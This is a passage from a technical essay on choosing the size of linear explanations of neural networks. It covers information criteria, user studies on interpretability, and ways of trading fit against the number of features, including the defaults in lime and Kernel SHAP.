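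AIC tests whether a sample of n queries estimates a feature's weight well enough for including the feature to improve predictions. BIC applies a stricter test, closer to whether the sample can distinguish the weight from zero. Neither accounts for the effort of reading another feature or for what the reader would do with a slightly better fit.

### Can random inputs stand in for noise?

Defenders of the criteria have a good reply. Analysts usually choose queries at random, so the fitted weights vary from sample to sample even if the network doesn't. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split an output into three parts:

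output = best linear prediction + nonlinearity + noise

The best linear prediction uses the weights that minimize the error over the distribution of inputs. Nonlinearity is the difference between this prediction and the part of the output that the inputs determine. A deterministic network has no noise, but its nonlinearity varies from input to input, so a random sample of inputs gives a random sample of errors.

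Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of five noiseless points on the same curve. Least squares fits a different line to each set, but it would fit the same line to both if the points came from a straight line. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to other kinds of regression and concludes that analysts should treat random inputs as random.

This largely justifies AIC for random queries to the example network, where the missing product acts like noise of variance 1. On average, the five-feature explanation has an MSE of about 1 − 6/n on the queries used for fitting and 1 + 6/n on new ones. The gap of 12/n matches the standard formula for five weights and an intercept.

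The match depends on the errors being spread evenly over the inputs. Suppose a word such as "not" appears in 10% of the queries. The explanation's error is +1 or −1 with equal probability when the word is present, and zero when it is absent. The word has no average effect, so its best weight is zero. The usual formula gives the estimated weight a variance of 1.1/n, but its real variance is 10/n, because all the errors fall on the tenth of the queries that contain the word. AIC would include the word about 64% of the time, compared with the usual 16%. BIC would include it about 38% of the time with 1,000 queries.

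Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), a version of AIC for models that aren't exactly true, adjusts the penalty using the pattern of errors. Its penalty for this word would be about 18, compared with AIC's 2. For z₅ in the example network, where the errors are even, the TIC penalty would be 1.96.

Uneven errors are common in ordinary data. Buja and colleagues fitted a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. Replacing the usual standard errors with ones that allow for nonlinearity raised the standard error for the share of industrial property from 0.321 to 0.592, which made an apparently clear effect doubtful. It lowered the standard error for median income from 0.187 to 0.108. AIC's penalty can therefore be too high or too low.

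To correct for random inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani split the additional error at new inputs into excess variance, which comes from noise, and excess bias, which comes from nonlinearity. They prove that neither is negative for least squares. A deterministic network has only the excess bias. Their method for estimating it uses the shortcut formula for leave-one-out error, so making this correction leads back to cross-validation.

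The reply is also weaker for a network than for a survey, because the analyst controls the inputs. A regression on 5,000 random queries to the example network gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.014. The analyst introduced this error by sampling and can remove it by averaging the results for each distinct input and giving all 32 inputs equal weight, which recovers the exact coefficients.

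The reply supports BIC less than it supports AIC. Random inputs explain why fitted weights vary, but BIC approximates the probability of the outputs under a model with noise. Under such a model, querying the same input twice would almost never give the same output. In 5,000 queries, repeated inputs always gave identical outputs, which rules out the noise in all five candidates. BIC is still useful for excluding words that the network ignores, but its score is hard to interpret as the probability that an explanation is true.

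So the reply justifies using AIC as a rough estimate of prediction error when the inputs are a random sample from a much larger set and the errors are fairly even. It doesn't show that either criterion measures how many features an explanation should have.

### Nearness weights and exact fits

For local explanations, it is also unclear what n in the formulas should be. Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 random queries to the example network and explains the input where every feature is +1. The analyst divides a query's weight by 4 for each feature that differs from that input. Then n could be the number of queries, the sum of the nearness weights (about 95), or the effective sample size (about 215), which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

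With these nearness weights, leaving out z₅ raises the weighted MSE from 0.4096 to 0.4160, so including it lowers the first term by 0.0155n.

| Value used for n | Fall in first term | AIC's choice | BIC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.5 | keep z₅ | keep z₅ |
| 215 | 3.3 | keep z₅ | drop z₅ |
| 95 | 1.5 | drop z₅ | drop z₅ |

None of these values is right in general, because the precision of a weight also depends on where the errors are. Here the largest errors are far from the explained input and have little influence, so the weight on z₅ is more precise than even n = 1,000 implies.

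Narrow neighbourhoods also push the criteria towards longer explanations, although people often want a local explanation because it should be short. Buja and colleagues note that a linear model looks more nearly correct over a narrow range of inputs. The closer fit makes smaller weights easier to detect. If z₂ is +1 in 90% of the queries instead of half, the residual variance of the five-feature explanation falls from 1.00 to 0.36, and AIC accepts z₅ at about 73 queries instead of 200.

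If z₂ is always +1, the network is exactly linear in the other four features, so the explanation that uses all four has an RSS of zero. Since ln 0 is minus infinity, AIC and BIC rank it above any shorter explanation, however large the penalty per feature. The same would happen if an exact explanation needed 200 features. An exact fit can also be meaningless, because a regression with five features and an intercept can usually fit the outputs of six queries perfectly, whatever they are.

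In practice, a computer's rounding errors leave a tiny positive RSS. With 1,000 queries, if rounding gives one exact explanation twice the RSS of another, the fit terms in their scores differ by 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693, which is more than AIC's penalty for 346 features.

### What the software needs

In Python, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LassoLarsIC* applies both criteria to the lasso. KernelSHAP's software used it by default with AIC before switching to a fixed number of features. LassoLarsIC divides RSS by an estimate of the noise variance, as Cp does, instead of taking the logarithm of RSS. Unless the user supplies the variance, LassoLarsIC estimates it from a least-squares regression on all the features. This estimate requires the number of queries to exceed the number of features plus one (for the intercept), so it can't be computed for a 300-word review with 200 queries.

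The user can't enter the network's true noise variance, because it is zero and the formula divides by it. Any positive number works, but choosing one means choosing how much fit each feature must add. For example, to make AIC require a gain of 0.01 in R² from each feature of the example network with 10,000 queries, the user would have to enter a noise variance of 1,113, although the whole output has a variance of only 22.26.

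LassoLarsIC also scores the lasso's shrunken weights without refitting them. In the example network, the four-feature explanation on the lasso path has an MSE of 1.05 just before z₅ enters, compared with 1.01 after refitting. With a noise variance of 1, AIC would accept z₅ at about 40 queries and BIC at about 90. LassoLarsIC's fitting function takes no sample weights, so an analyst using nearness weights has to rescale the data first.

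### Scores that cannot be compared

A single AIC or BIC value does not measure how good an explanation is. If an output has a variance of 0.0001, an explanation with no features scores about −9,200 on 1,000 queries, although its R² is zero. Multiplying every output by 10 adds n ln 100 to every score, or about 4,600 for 1,000 queries. Scores for two classes of a classifier, two networks, or probabilities and log-odds are therefore not directly comparable.

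Scores from different samples aren't comparable either. For the example network, 4z₁ + 2z₂ has an AIC of about 45 with 50 queries, while the closer-fitting 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ has an AIC of about 122 with 500. The second score is higher only because it sums the misfit over ten times as many queries.

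## How many features can a person use?

Cross-validation, AIC and BIC don't measure how many features a reader can use, so researchers who want a short explanation usually cap the number. They often justify the cap by the limits of the human mind. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), for example, cites "human cognitive limits" as a reason to keep explanations to four or five features. The cap also keeps down the number of samples, because the number needed for the method's guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of features. Going from 5 features to 10 would multiply it by about 16.

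### The number seven

Such limits usually come from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory (the memory that keeps information available while someone is using it). An item can be a group of smaller ones. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

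It is hard to convert this limit into a number of features. To predict an output from 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ without looking at the formula, a person must remember ten items: three feature names, three weights, the three values for the current input and a running total. Someone who notices that each weight is half the one before can remember the weights as one item. Someone with the explanation on a screen needs to remember little more than the running total. The same limit could therefore justify two features or twenty, depending on the situation. Lage and colleagues conclude that only experiments with explanations can determine how sparse they should be.

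Most of these experiments measure simulation, in which a person predicts a model's output. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how a change to the input would affect the output, or picks a change that would alter the model's decision.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. The experiments used a linear regression as the model itself, rather than as an explanation of another model, so the weights described the model exactly.

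Participants used a regression to help them estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Some had a regression on two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one on eight features. In each group, some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers gave the two regressions the same intercept and the same weights on bathrooms and floor area. They also chose ordinary apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

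In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. In the groups with a model, they first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who saw eight did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

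Being able to predict the model didn't make people rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two weights made estimates no closer to the model's predictions than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5). On average, they would have done better by copying the model. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

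A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured reliance in another way. Participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The reliance score runs from 0 for someone who ignores the model to 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. It again did not differ significantly between two visible weights and eight hidden ones (p = 0.205).

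Seeing a model's weights sometimes made people worse at catching a large error. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. In the third experiment the two groups did not differ, perhaps because people who had already priced the apartment themselves had noticed its odd layout.

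Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment. They tested this on another 800 people and warned half of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, visible weights again made people accept more of the error (p < 0.001). With the warning, the weights made no significant difference (p = 0.996 for one unusual apartment and 0.101 for an even more unusual one). This experiment used only the two-feature regression, so even a very short explanation can distract people.

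The experiments compared only two-feature and eight-feature models, so they don't show where between two and eight people begin to struggle. The number of features may also not be the only reason people struggled. The eight-feature regression had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that this could have confused people or looked like a mistake.

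### Three weights or six

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) report the closest test of linear explanations of a neural network. They trained one small network to classify wines as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each using six features. Some of their 340 participants saw a linear explanation with three non-zero weights, others saw one with six, and the rest saw decision trees or a mixture of trees and weights. Everyone predicted the network's decision in 40 cases and then, in 40 more, tried to reverse it by changing one feature.

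The size of the explanation had no significant effect. The researchers don't give an estimate of the difference, and their twelve groups averaged only about 28 people each, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also selected the cases so that every explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, which meant the three extra weights didn't improve the fit. The result suggests that going from three weights to six makes an explanation little harder for the reader to use, but it doesn't show whether people can benefit from the closer fit that extra weights usually bring.

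Interviews with 24 students suggest why the extra weights made so little difference. Some students multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results, but rounded the numbers and skipped small contributions. Others remembered only whether each weight was positive or negative and estimated the rest by eye. Rough sums were unreliable when the total was close to zero.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (*CoAX*, 2026) found similar habits in 20 interviews about LIME and SHAP explanations with five features. When the explanation showed each feature's contribution as a bar pointing towards one answer or the other, participants added up the bars. They often looked only at the longest ones and turned to the shorter ones when the case was close.

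A reader who uses only the largest weights gets little from a longer explanation. Suppose someone has the five-feature explanation of the example network but uses only its two largest weights. They predict the output with 4z₁ + 2z₂, as if they had never seen the other three features.

If the reader only needs to say whether the output is above zero, the extra weights don't help, even if the reader uses them all. The weight on z₁ is 4 and the other four add up to 3.6, so z₁ alone determines the sign of the prediction. The explanations of sizes 1 to 5 therefore give the same answer for every input. An experiment that asks only for yes/no decisions could miss large differences in how well the explanations predict the output itself.

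People also match a network's output far less often than its explanation would allow. In *Rules or Weights?*, anyone who calculated the weighted sum exactly would have matched the network in 90% of cases. People who could see the weights matched the mushroom network in 65.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and people with decision trees matched it in 78.7%. For wine, participants working from memory did better with weights than with trees (72.3% against 63.9%). These figures may overstate how well people use either format, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how the display worked.

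In the *CoAX* study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied the number of features from one to nine, but with simulated participants. They built a computer model of how people reason and fitted it to the answers of 335 real people. As the number of features rose, the simulated participants became less accurate without an explanation and more accurate when shown signed contributions. The researchers offer this result as a hypothesis for future experiments. If confirmed, it would conflict with a fixed limit of four or five features, at least for people who can add up bars on a screen.

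### Guessing and editing from memory

A local explanation shown during the test can give the answer away. If most of the highlighted words in a review count towards "fake", the classifier probably labelled it fake, and a participant can guess this without understanding anything about the classifier. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, avoided this by showing explanations only after participants had guessed, so the guesses measured what people had learned from earlier examples.

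In one study, 173 participants tried to predict whether a classifier would label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One of the classifiers was a logistic regression on the words in the review, so its weights fully described it. Participants guessed its output correctly 53.1% of the time without seeing the weights and 54.5% of the time with them, which was not a significant improvement.

The other classifier was BERT, a neural language model. The researchers explained it with LIME, with integrated gradients (a method based on how the output changes as the input moves away from a reference point) and with a global linear explanation. For the global explanation, they trained a linear classifier to reproduce BERT's decisions on 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. They highlighted words in each review according to this classifier's weights. One group also saw a list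 of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label, 40 in all.

After each guess, participants edited the review to make BERT less confident in its label, without changing the opinion the review expressed. In the table, the guessing results come from the whole experiment, and the editing results come from test reviews, where participants saw no explanation.

| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Average fall in BERT's confidence (points) | Labels reversed |
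|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Linear explanation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Linear explanation and 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. But the linear explanation with the list of words more than doubled both measures of editing, while the improvement from the linear explanation alone fell just short of significance at the 5% level. Nobody could combine anywhere near forty words in their head, but an editor doesn't have to, because one word that counts towards "genuine" is enough to improve an edit. About one edit in five used a word from the list. Guessing the label is harder because it requires weighing all the words in a review against each other.

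Explanations can help people predict from memory when there is less to remember. In the *CoAX* study, people who had practised with five-feature explanations usually predicted better after the explanations were removed than people who had never had any, though results varied between datasets. The five features were the same in every case, whereas each hotel review had a new set of words.

### Length and new concepts

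Lage and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity slow people down, using sets of rules rather than regressions. Participants read rules about which foods an imaginary alien would want in certain weather or moods, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In a parallel version, the rules matched symptoms to medicines. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long breaks.

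The explanations had 2, 5 or 10 lines, or introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts. Each new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out before applying a rule. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra concept added about six. Giving a concept its own name and definition made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than leaving the conditions inside the rule. Neither length nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer.

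These times don't apply directly to weighted sums, but a linear explanation can also contain new concepts. The feature m, which is +1 when at least two of three words are present, counts as one feature, but a reader has to learn what it means and check three words to find its value. The product z₁z₂ has the same drawback. If Lage and colleagues' result holds for regressions, replacing several familiar features with one unfamiliar feature could make an explanation slower to use even though it has fewer features.

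### What the person has to do

The best number of features also depends on the task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested three tasks with explanations that gave each feature a weight. They wrote the functions to be explained themselves instead of training a network, and presented them as facts about the health of aliens. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation:

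- faithful, which matched the function as closely as possible near each input
- sparse, which used few features
- robust, which changed little between similar inputs
- both sparse and robust

Within these restrictions, the researchers made each explanation as faithful as they could. They first tried the combinations on simulated users, then recruited 287 people, 156 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Each person studied 10 examples and answered 30 test questions. The groups were very small, with a median of 10 people.

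In the first task, participants had to detect whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. Faithful explanations worked best (p < 0.01 against each of the others). The forbidden trait's weight was often as small as 0.05, and a sparse explanation drops small weights first. A sparse explanation of the example network could likewise omit z₅, because leaving it out barely changes R². If z₅ stood for a word that reveals someone's gender, an auditor would need to know that the network uses it.

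In the second task, participants predicted whether a change in one measurement would raise or lower a risk score. They did significantly better with robust explanations than with sparse ones (p < 0.01). The function had a steady trend with small ripples, and the robust explanations described the trend while the faithful ones followed the ripples. However, many people with robust explanations ignored them and worked out the trend from the examples, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

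In the third task, forward simulation, participants predicted whether an alien was healthy. The simulated users did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations when they could calculate the whole weighted sum, but did better with sparse ones when they could use only the two largest weights. Nofshin and colleagues put some of the real participants under time pressure to limit their effort in a similar way.

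They report that sparse explanations then beat faithful ones (p < 0.01), but their results table shows no significant difference across all participants. The advantage may hold only for the better-scoring half of each group (about five people), which they analysed separately. Sparsity plausibly matters more when people are in a hurry, and the interviews about skipped contributions also suggest this, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

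### How much fit a person notices

A longer explanation usually fits better, so it also matters whether people benefit from better fit. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Each chart had highlighting that was supposed to mark the part behind the AI's decision. The highlighting overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants did 20 more without it.

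People were less accurate with 70% overlap than with 100%, but no less accurate with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. These percentages measure overlap in time, so 85% overlap is not the same as an R² of 0.85. The experiment still suggests that people may gain nothing from some improvements in fit that an analyst can easily measure.

Baer and colleagues also found that averages can be misleading. Worse highlighting reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate, and even perfect highlighting helped only some people. Similarly, some participants in Nofshin and colleagues' study scored near a perfect 30 out of 30, while others scored near 15, the score expected from guessing. An average of 75% could therefore come from a group in which half the people understand the explanation completely and half don't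 understand it at all.

A good simulation score doesn't prove that a person understands the AI. Some participants who accurately predicted what the AI would decide described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what it had used to make its decisions.

### What people prefer

When people choose between explanations without having to use them, they often prefer the longer one. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of explanations, one with three features and one with six, for why someone had seen an advert or why a bank had made a loan decision. The explanations also differed in format and in how specific their features were, and the researchers separated these effects statistically.

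In the first study, of 216 people, respondents preferred explanations with six features for both adverts and rejected loans. Under the standard model for such choices, the estimates imply that an average respondent would pick the longer explanation about 66% of the time for adverts and 72% for loans, all else equal. A second study, of 960 people, covered approved and rejected applications for small and large loans. Respondents again preferred six features, except for rejected small loans, where the difference was not significant.

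Respondents judged what a fictional customer would want and didn't have to predict or change any decision. Lage and colleagues' participants had to use their explanations, and they rated the longer ones as harder to use, perhaps partly because online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly. Someone who has just been refused a loan may reasonably want to see six reasons, even if they would make equally good predictions with three.

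People's confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw two weights rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people whose model had eight hidden weights, yet they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was completely correct. Linear explanations of neural networks are rarely exact, so an analyst should test whether people can use one by giving them a task instead of asking whether they like it.

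## How should fit be traded against size?

The experiments with people don't establish one number of features that suits every reader and task, so an analyst who wants a short explanation still has to decide how much fit to give up. The analyst can first discard any explanation that fits worse than another of the same size or smaller. For the example network, this rules out 4z₁ + z₃, which has an R² of 0.764, because 4z₁ + 2z₂ has the same size and an R² of 0.898. It also rules out the lasso's three-feature explanation before refitting, because the best two-feature explanation fits better.

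The remaining explanations form the frontier. For each of them, no other explanation of the same or smaller size fits better. The example network's frontier has six explanations, including the one with no features, which always predicts the average output.

| Size | Feature added | R² | Gain in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | – |
| 1 | z₁ | 0.7188 | 0.7188 |
| 2 | z₂ | 0.8985 | 0.1797 |
| 3 | z₃ | 0.9434 | 0.0449 |
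| 4 | z₄ | 0.9546 | 0.0112 |
| 5 | z₅ | 0.9551 | 0.0004 |

An analyst who hasn't run every input should draw the frontier from new queries, because a larger explanation can fit them worse. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested decision trees as explanations and measured fit by AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. On one dataset, the AUC was 0.858 for trees with about 3 features and 0.764 for trees with about 20, so the larger trees were off the frontier. The paper's own method, FLEX, generally improved as it used more features, and the paper concludes that the choice of size hardly matters for FLEX. But the paper tested FLEX on the data FLEX had been fitted to, where such a drop is much less likely.

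### A cap, a floor, a price or the bend

With a cap, the analyst takes the best explanation that has at most K features. A cap of three gives 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃. The reader knows the maximum length in advance, and the analyst can base K on experiments with similar readers. But a cap sets no minimum fit. If a network added up ten independent, equally important words, the best three-feature explanation would have an R² of only 0.3, and the rule would return it without a warning. *φ-Table* (2025) compared three-, five- and seven-feature explanations of random forests. Fit usually improved with size, and often the biggest improvement came between three and five, so a cap of three would have left out useful features.

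With a floor, the analyst instead takes the smallest explanation that reaches a chosen fit. For the example network, an R² of at least 0.9 requires three features. A floor ensures an adequate fit but does not limit the number of features, and the network with ten equal words would need nine for the same floor. The choice can also depend too much on the exact floor. The two-feature explanation of the example network misses 0.9 by less than 0.002, so a floor of 0.89 would accept it.

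Sometimes no candidate explanation reaches the floor on fit. In the example network, no weighted sum of the five features has an R² of 0.96, because the product z₁z₂ isn't among them. Butler and colleagues saw a similar limit with real models. As they increased the number of queries, the lasso's fit levelled off, while their method, which can include interactions between features, kept improving. An analyst who can't reach the floor has to add products to the candidates, lower the floor or explain fewer inputs.

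Another approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from R² for each feature and pick the explanation with the highest result. The analyst sets the penalty to the amount of fit a feature must add to be worth reading. With a penalty of 0.02, the explanation of the example network has three features, because the third adds 0.045 and the fourth only 0.011. With a penalty of 0.05, it has two. A penalty is the most direct way to state the trade-off, and it lets the length of the explanation vary with the network. But few people could say whether a feature is worth 0.02 or 0.05 of R² to them, and a small change in the penalty can change the explanation abruptly. If ten words each add 0.1, a penalty of 0.09 selects all ten and a penalty of 0.11 selects none.

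A fixed penalty per feature can also miss points on the frontier. Take the earlier network whose output is a + b + c, with the extra feature m for "at least two of the three words are present". The best explanations with one, two and three features have R² values of 0.750, 0.778 and 1.000, so the second feature adds 0.028 and the third adds 0.222. Any penalty low enough to justify adding the second feature also justifies adding the third, so no penalty selects exactly two. Penalties above 0.75 select no features, those between 0.125 and 0.75 select one, and those below 0.125 select three. A cap of two features does select the two-feature explanation.

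On a graph of R² against size, the missed point lies below the straight line between its neighbours. A penalty that grows with the square of the size wouldn't select it either. Many readers lose little by this, since the second feature adds so little to R², but it matters to someone who can use two features but not three. The example network has no missed points because its features are uncorrelated, so each one adds less than the one before.

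The bend, or knee, is the point where the frontier turns from steep to flat. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) gives a common definition. The analyst rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, draws a line between the two ends of the frontier, and picks the frontier point farthest from that line. This seems attractive because the analyst doesn't have to choose a number. On the example network's frontier for sizes 1 to 5, the bend is at two features.

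However, choosing the point farthest from the line implicitly penalizes each feature by the average gain in fit per feature between the line's two ends. The ends therefore determine the choice, and they are often arbitrary. An analyst might include the empty explanation, or might add five words that the network ignores. Each of those words would appear to improve the fit slightly by chance, which would extend the frontier to ten features.

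| Sizes on the frontier | Average gain per feature | Bend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.191 | 1 feature |
| 1 to 5 | 0.059 | 2 features |
| 1 to 10 | 0.026 | 3 features |

*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) describes the same difficulty in choosing fast substitutes for chemistry calculations, where accuracy is traded against running time. The paper picks the bend by eye, arguing that the curves differ too much in shape and scale for one automatic rule and that automatic methods react to small random changes in the curve. Choosing by eye avoids some silly answers, but two analysts may see the bend in different places.

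### BIC as a price

BIC also amounts to a penalty per feature. With n queries, it accepts another feature if that feature removes more than about ln n / n of the remaining misfit. Multiplying this share by 1 − R² gives the penalty in units of R². In the example network, 1 − R² is 0.045 before the fifth feature enters.

| Queries | BIC's price for the fifth feature, in R² |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0047 |
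| 650 | 0.00045 |
| 5,000 | 0.00008 |

The fifth feature improves the fit by about 0.00045, which is enough for inclusion under BIC once there are around 650 queries. A reader who wants each feature to add at least 0.02 wants the same at 32 queries as at 5,000. At 5,000, the minimum gain under BIC is about 260 times smaller than this reader's. An analyst who chooses a size by BIC therefore sets the minimum without asking the reader, and can lower it by running more queries.

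### When the smallest weight matters most

Suppose the example network scores loan applications, the bank approves every score above 0.5, and z₅ is a legally protected attribute such as the applicant's sex. For an applicant with z₁ and z₄ at +1 and z₂ and z₃ at −1, the first four features and the product contribute 4 − 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 to the score. If z₅ is +1, the score is 0.6 and the bank approves the loan, but if z₅ is −1, it is 0.4 and the bank refuses.

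The protected attribute, z₅, decides the outcome for this combination, one of 16 for the other four features. But it raises R² by only 0.0004, so every rule drops it first. Any cap below five features removes it, as does any R² floor up to 0.954, any per-feature penalty above 0.0005, and all three versions of the bend. An auditor who reads 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ could easily conclude that the network ignores the applicant's sex. Participants in Nofshin and colleagues' study had the same problem when they used sparse explanations to look for a forbidden trait.

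An auditor can keep z₅ in the explanation regardless of how much it adds to the fit, and choose the other features in the usual way. The result might be 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 0.1z₅, which has an R² of 0.944. Raising the minimum fit or lowering the penalty per feature is a poor remedy, because it lets in every other feature that adds at least as much as z₅.

A more reliable check is to run the network on pairs of inputs that differ only in z₅. Each pair's outputs differ by 0.2. Because the network has no noise, one pair is enough to prove that it uses z₅, and 16 pairs cover every case. Pairs also reveal effects that a linear weight can't show. If the network contained 0.1z₁z₅ in place of 0.1z₅, the best weight on z₅ would be zero, but flipping z₅ would still change every output by 0.2.

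### Explaining fewer inputs

No two-feature linear explanation of the example network reaches an R² of 0.9 over all inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage, the range of inputs over which an explanation should hold, as a third aim alongside fit and size. Reducing coverage usually allows a better fit at each size. For example, the network is linear over inputs that share the same value of z₂.

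| Inputs covered | Smallest explanation with R² of at least 0.9 | R² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ | 0.943 | 1.26 |
| The 16 with z₂ = −1 | 3z₁ + z₃ − 2 | 0.975 | 0.26 |
| The 16 with z₂ = +1 | 5z₁ + 2 | 0.952 | 1.26 |

R² is hard to compare between regions, but the MSE leads to the same conclusion. When z₂ is +1, one feature is enough to reach the error that requires three features over all the inputs.

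Poyiadzi and colleagues tested this on small datasets by varying the radius of the region. For a network trained on points arranged in circles, they fitted decision trees with no size limit, and the trees became simpler as the region shrank. On diabetes data, they fitted logistic regressions with a lasso penalty, using many penalty strengths and several radii. In smaller regions, accuracy was generally higher along the whole lasso path, and fewer weights were non-zero at its start. They also fitted 500 regressions at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. As the radius grew, accuracy tended to fall and the regressions varied slightly more. They show these results as plots and don't estimate how much coverage a feature is worth.

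*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* reports errors for explanations of neural networks with five non-zero weights each. When the sampling region narrowed from all inputs equally to inputs with about one feature in seven changed, the error fell by a factor of about three on census data and 1.7 on two regression datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the error didn't fall steadily, so narrowing the region doesn't always help.

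When two explanations are equally accurate and equally large, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with more coverage, because it applies to more cases. They suggest that users look at explanations for a range of region sizes instead of just one. This is sensible, but the reader also has to know where the region ends. It is easy to check whether a new email has z₂ = +1, but much harder to tell whether it falls inside a neighbourhood that fades gradually with distance.

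Several local explanations can also be combined to cover inputs that each one leaves out. For example, a reader could use 5z₁ + 2 when z₂ is +1 and 3z₁ + z₃ − 2 otherwise. Together they use only three features and have an R² of 0.966 over all 32 inputs, higher than any single linear explanation of the network. *ExplainReduce* (2025) applies this idea to large collections of local explanations. On most of its datasets, about five explanations were enough to match or beat the fidelity of the full collection. But the reader has to learn all five and how to tell which one applies, so the total size is larger than the size of each explanation suggests.

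### The defaults in lime and Kernel SHAP

Most users never choose a rule because the software has a default. For tabular data, lime limits an explanation to ten features. Its fitting function also returns the explanation's R², so a user can check how well the capped explanation fits, but the package doesn't use R² to choose the size. The limit is ten whether R² is 0.3 or 0.95.

Kernel SHAP now uses a different kind of rule by default to choose which features to keep. According to its documentation, the old default used AIC to select features if the queries covered less than 20% of the possible subsets of features, and otherwise kept them all. Kernel SHAP makes 2,048 queries plus two per feature by default, which covers 25% of the 8,192 subsets for 13 features and 13% of the subsets for 14. So with the default number of queries, AIC could remove features only when a table had 14 or more.

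Version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026), replaced this default with a limit of ten features. The new rule is easier to understand, and an explanation's length no longer depends on the number of queries. But a user who upgraded could get different explanations of the same model. For a table with 12 columns, the old default could return 12 non-zero values, and the new one returns at most ten.

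An omission is hard to notice in these explanations because the values always add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output. For the example network's all-(+1) input, the SHAP values are 4.5, 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 8.6. With a limit of four features, the remaining values must still add up to 8.6, so they include the 0.1 that should go to z₅, the protected attribute. A limit of ten features would keep all five of this network's inputs, but in a table with 50 columns it would probably drop a weak protected attribute.

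### ContextCite's penalty

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a fixed penalty to trade fit against size in ContextCite, their method for tracing a statement to its source sentences. ContextCite fits a lasso to the log-odds of the statement, with a penalty of 0.01 on the absolute weights in every experiment. In the main example, the document about Antarctica had 98 sentences, and 32 queries, each with a random half of them, were enough for a good fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the response.

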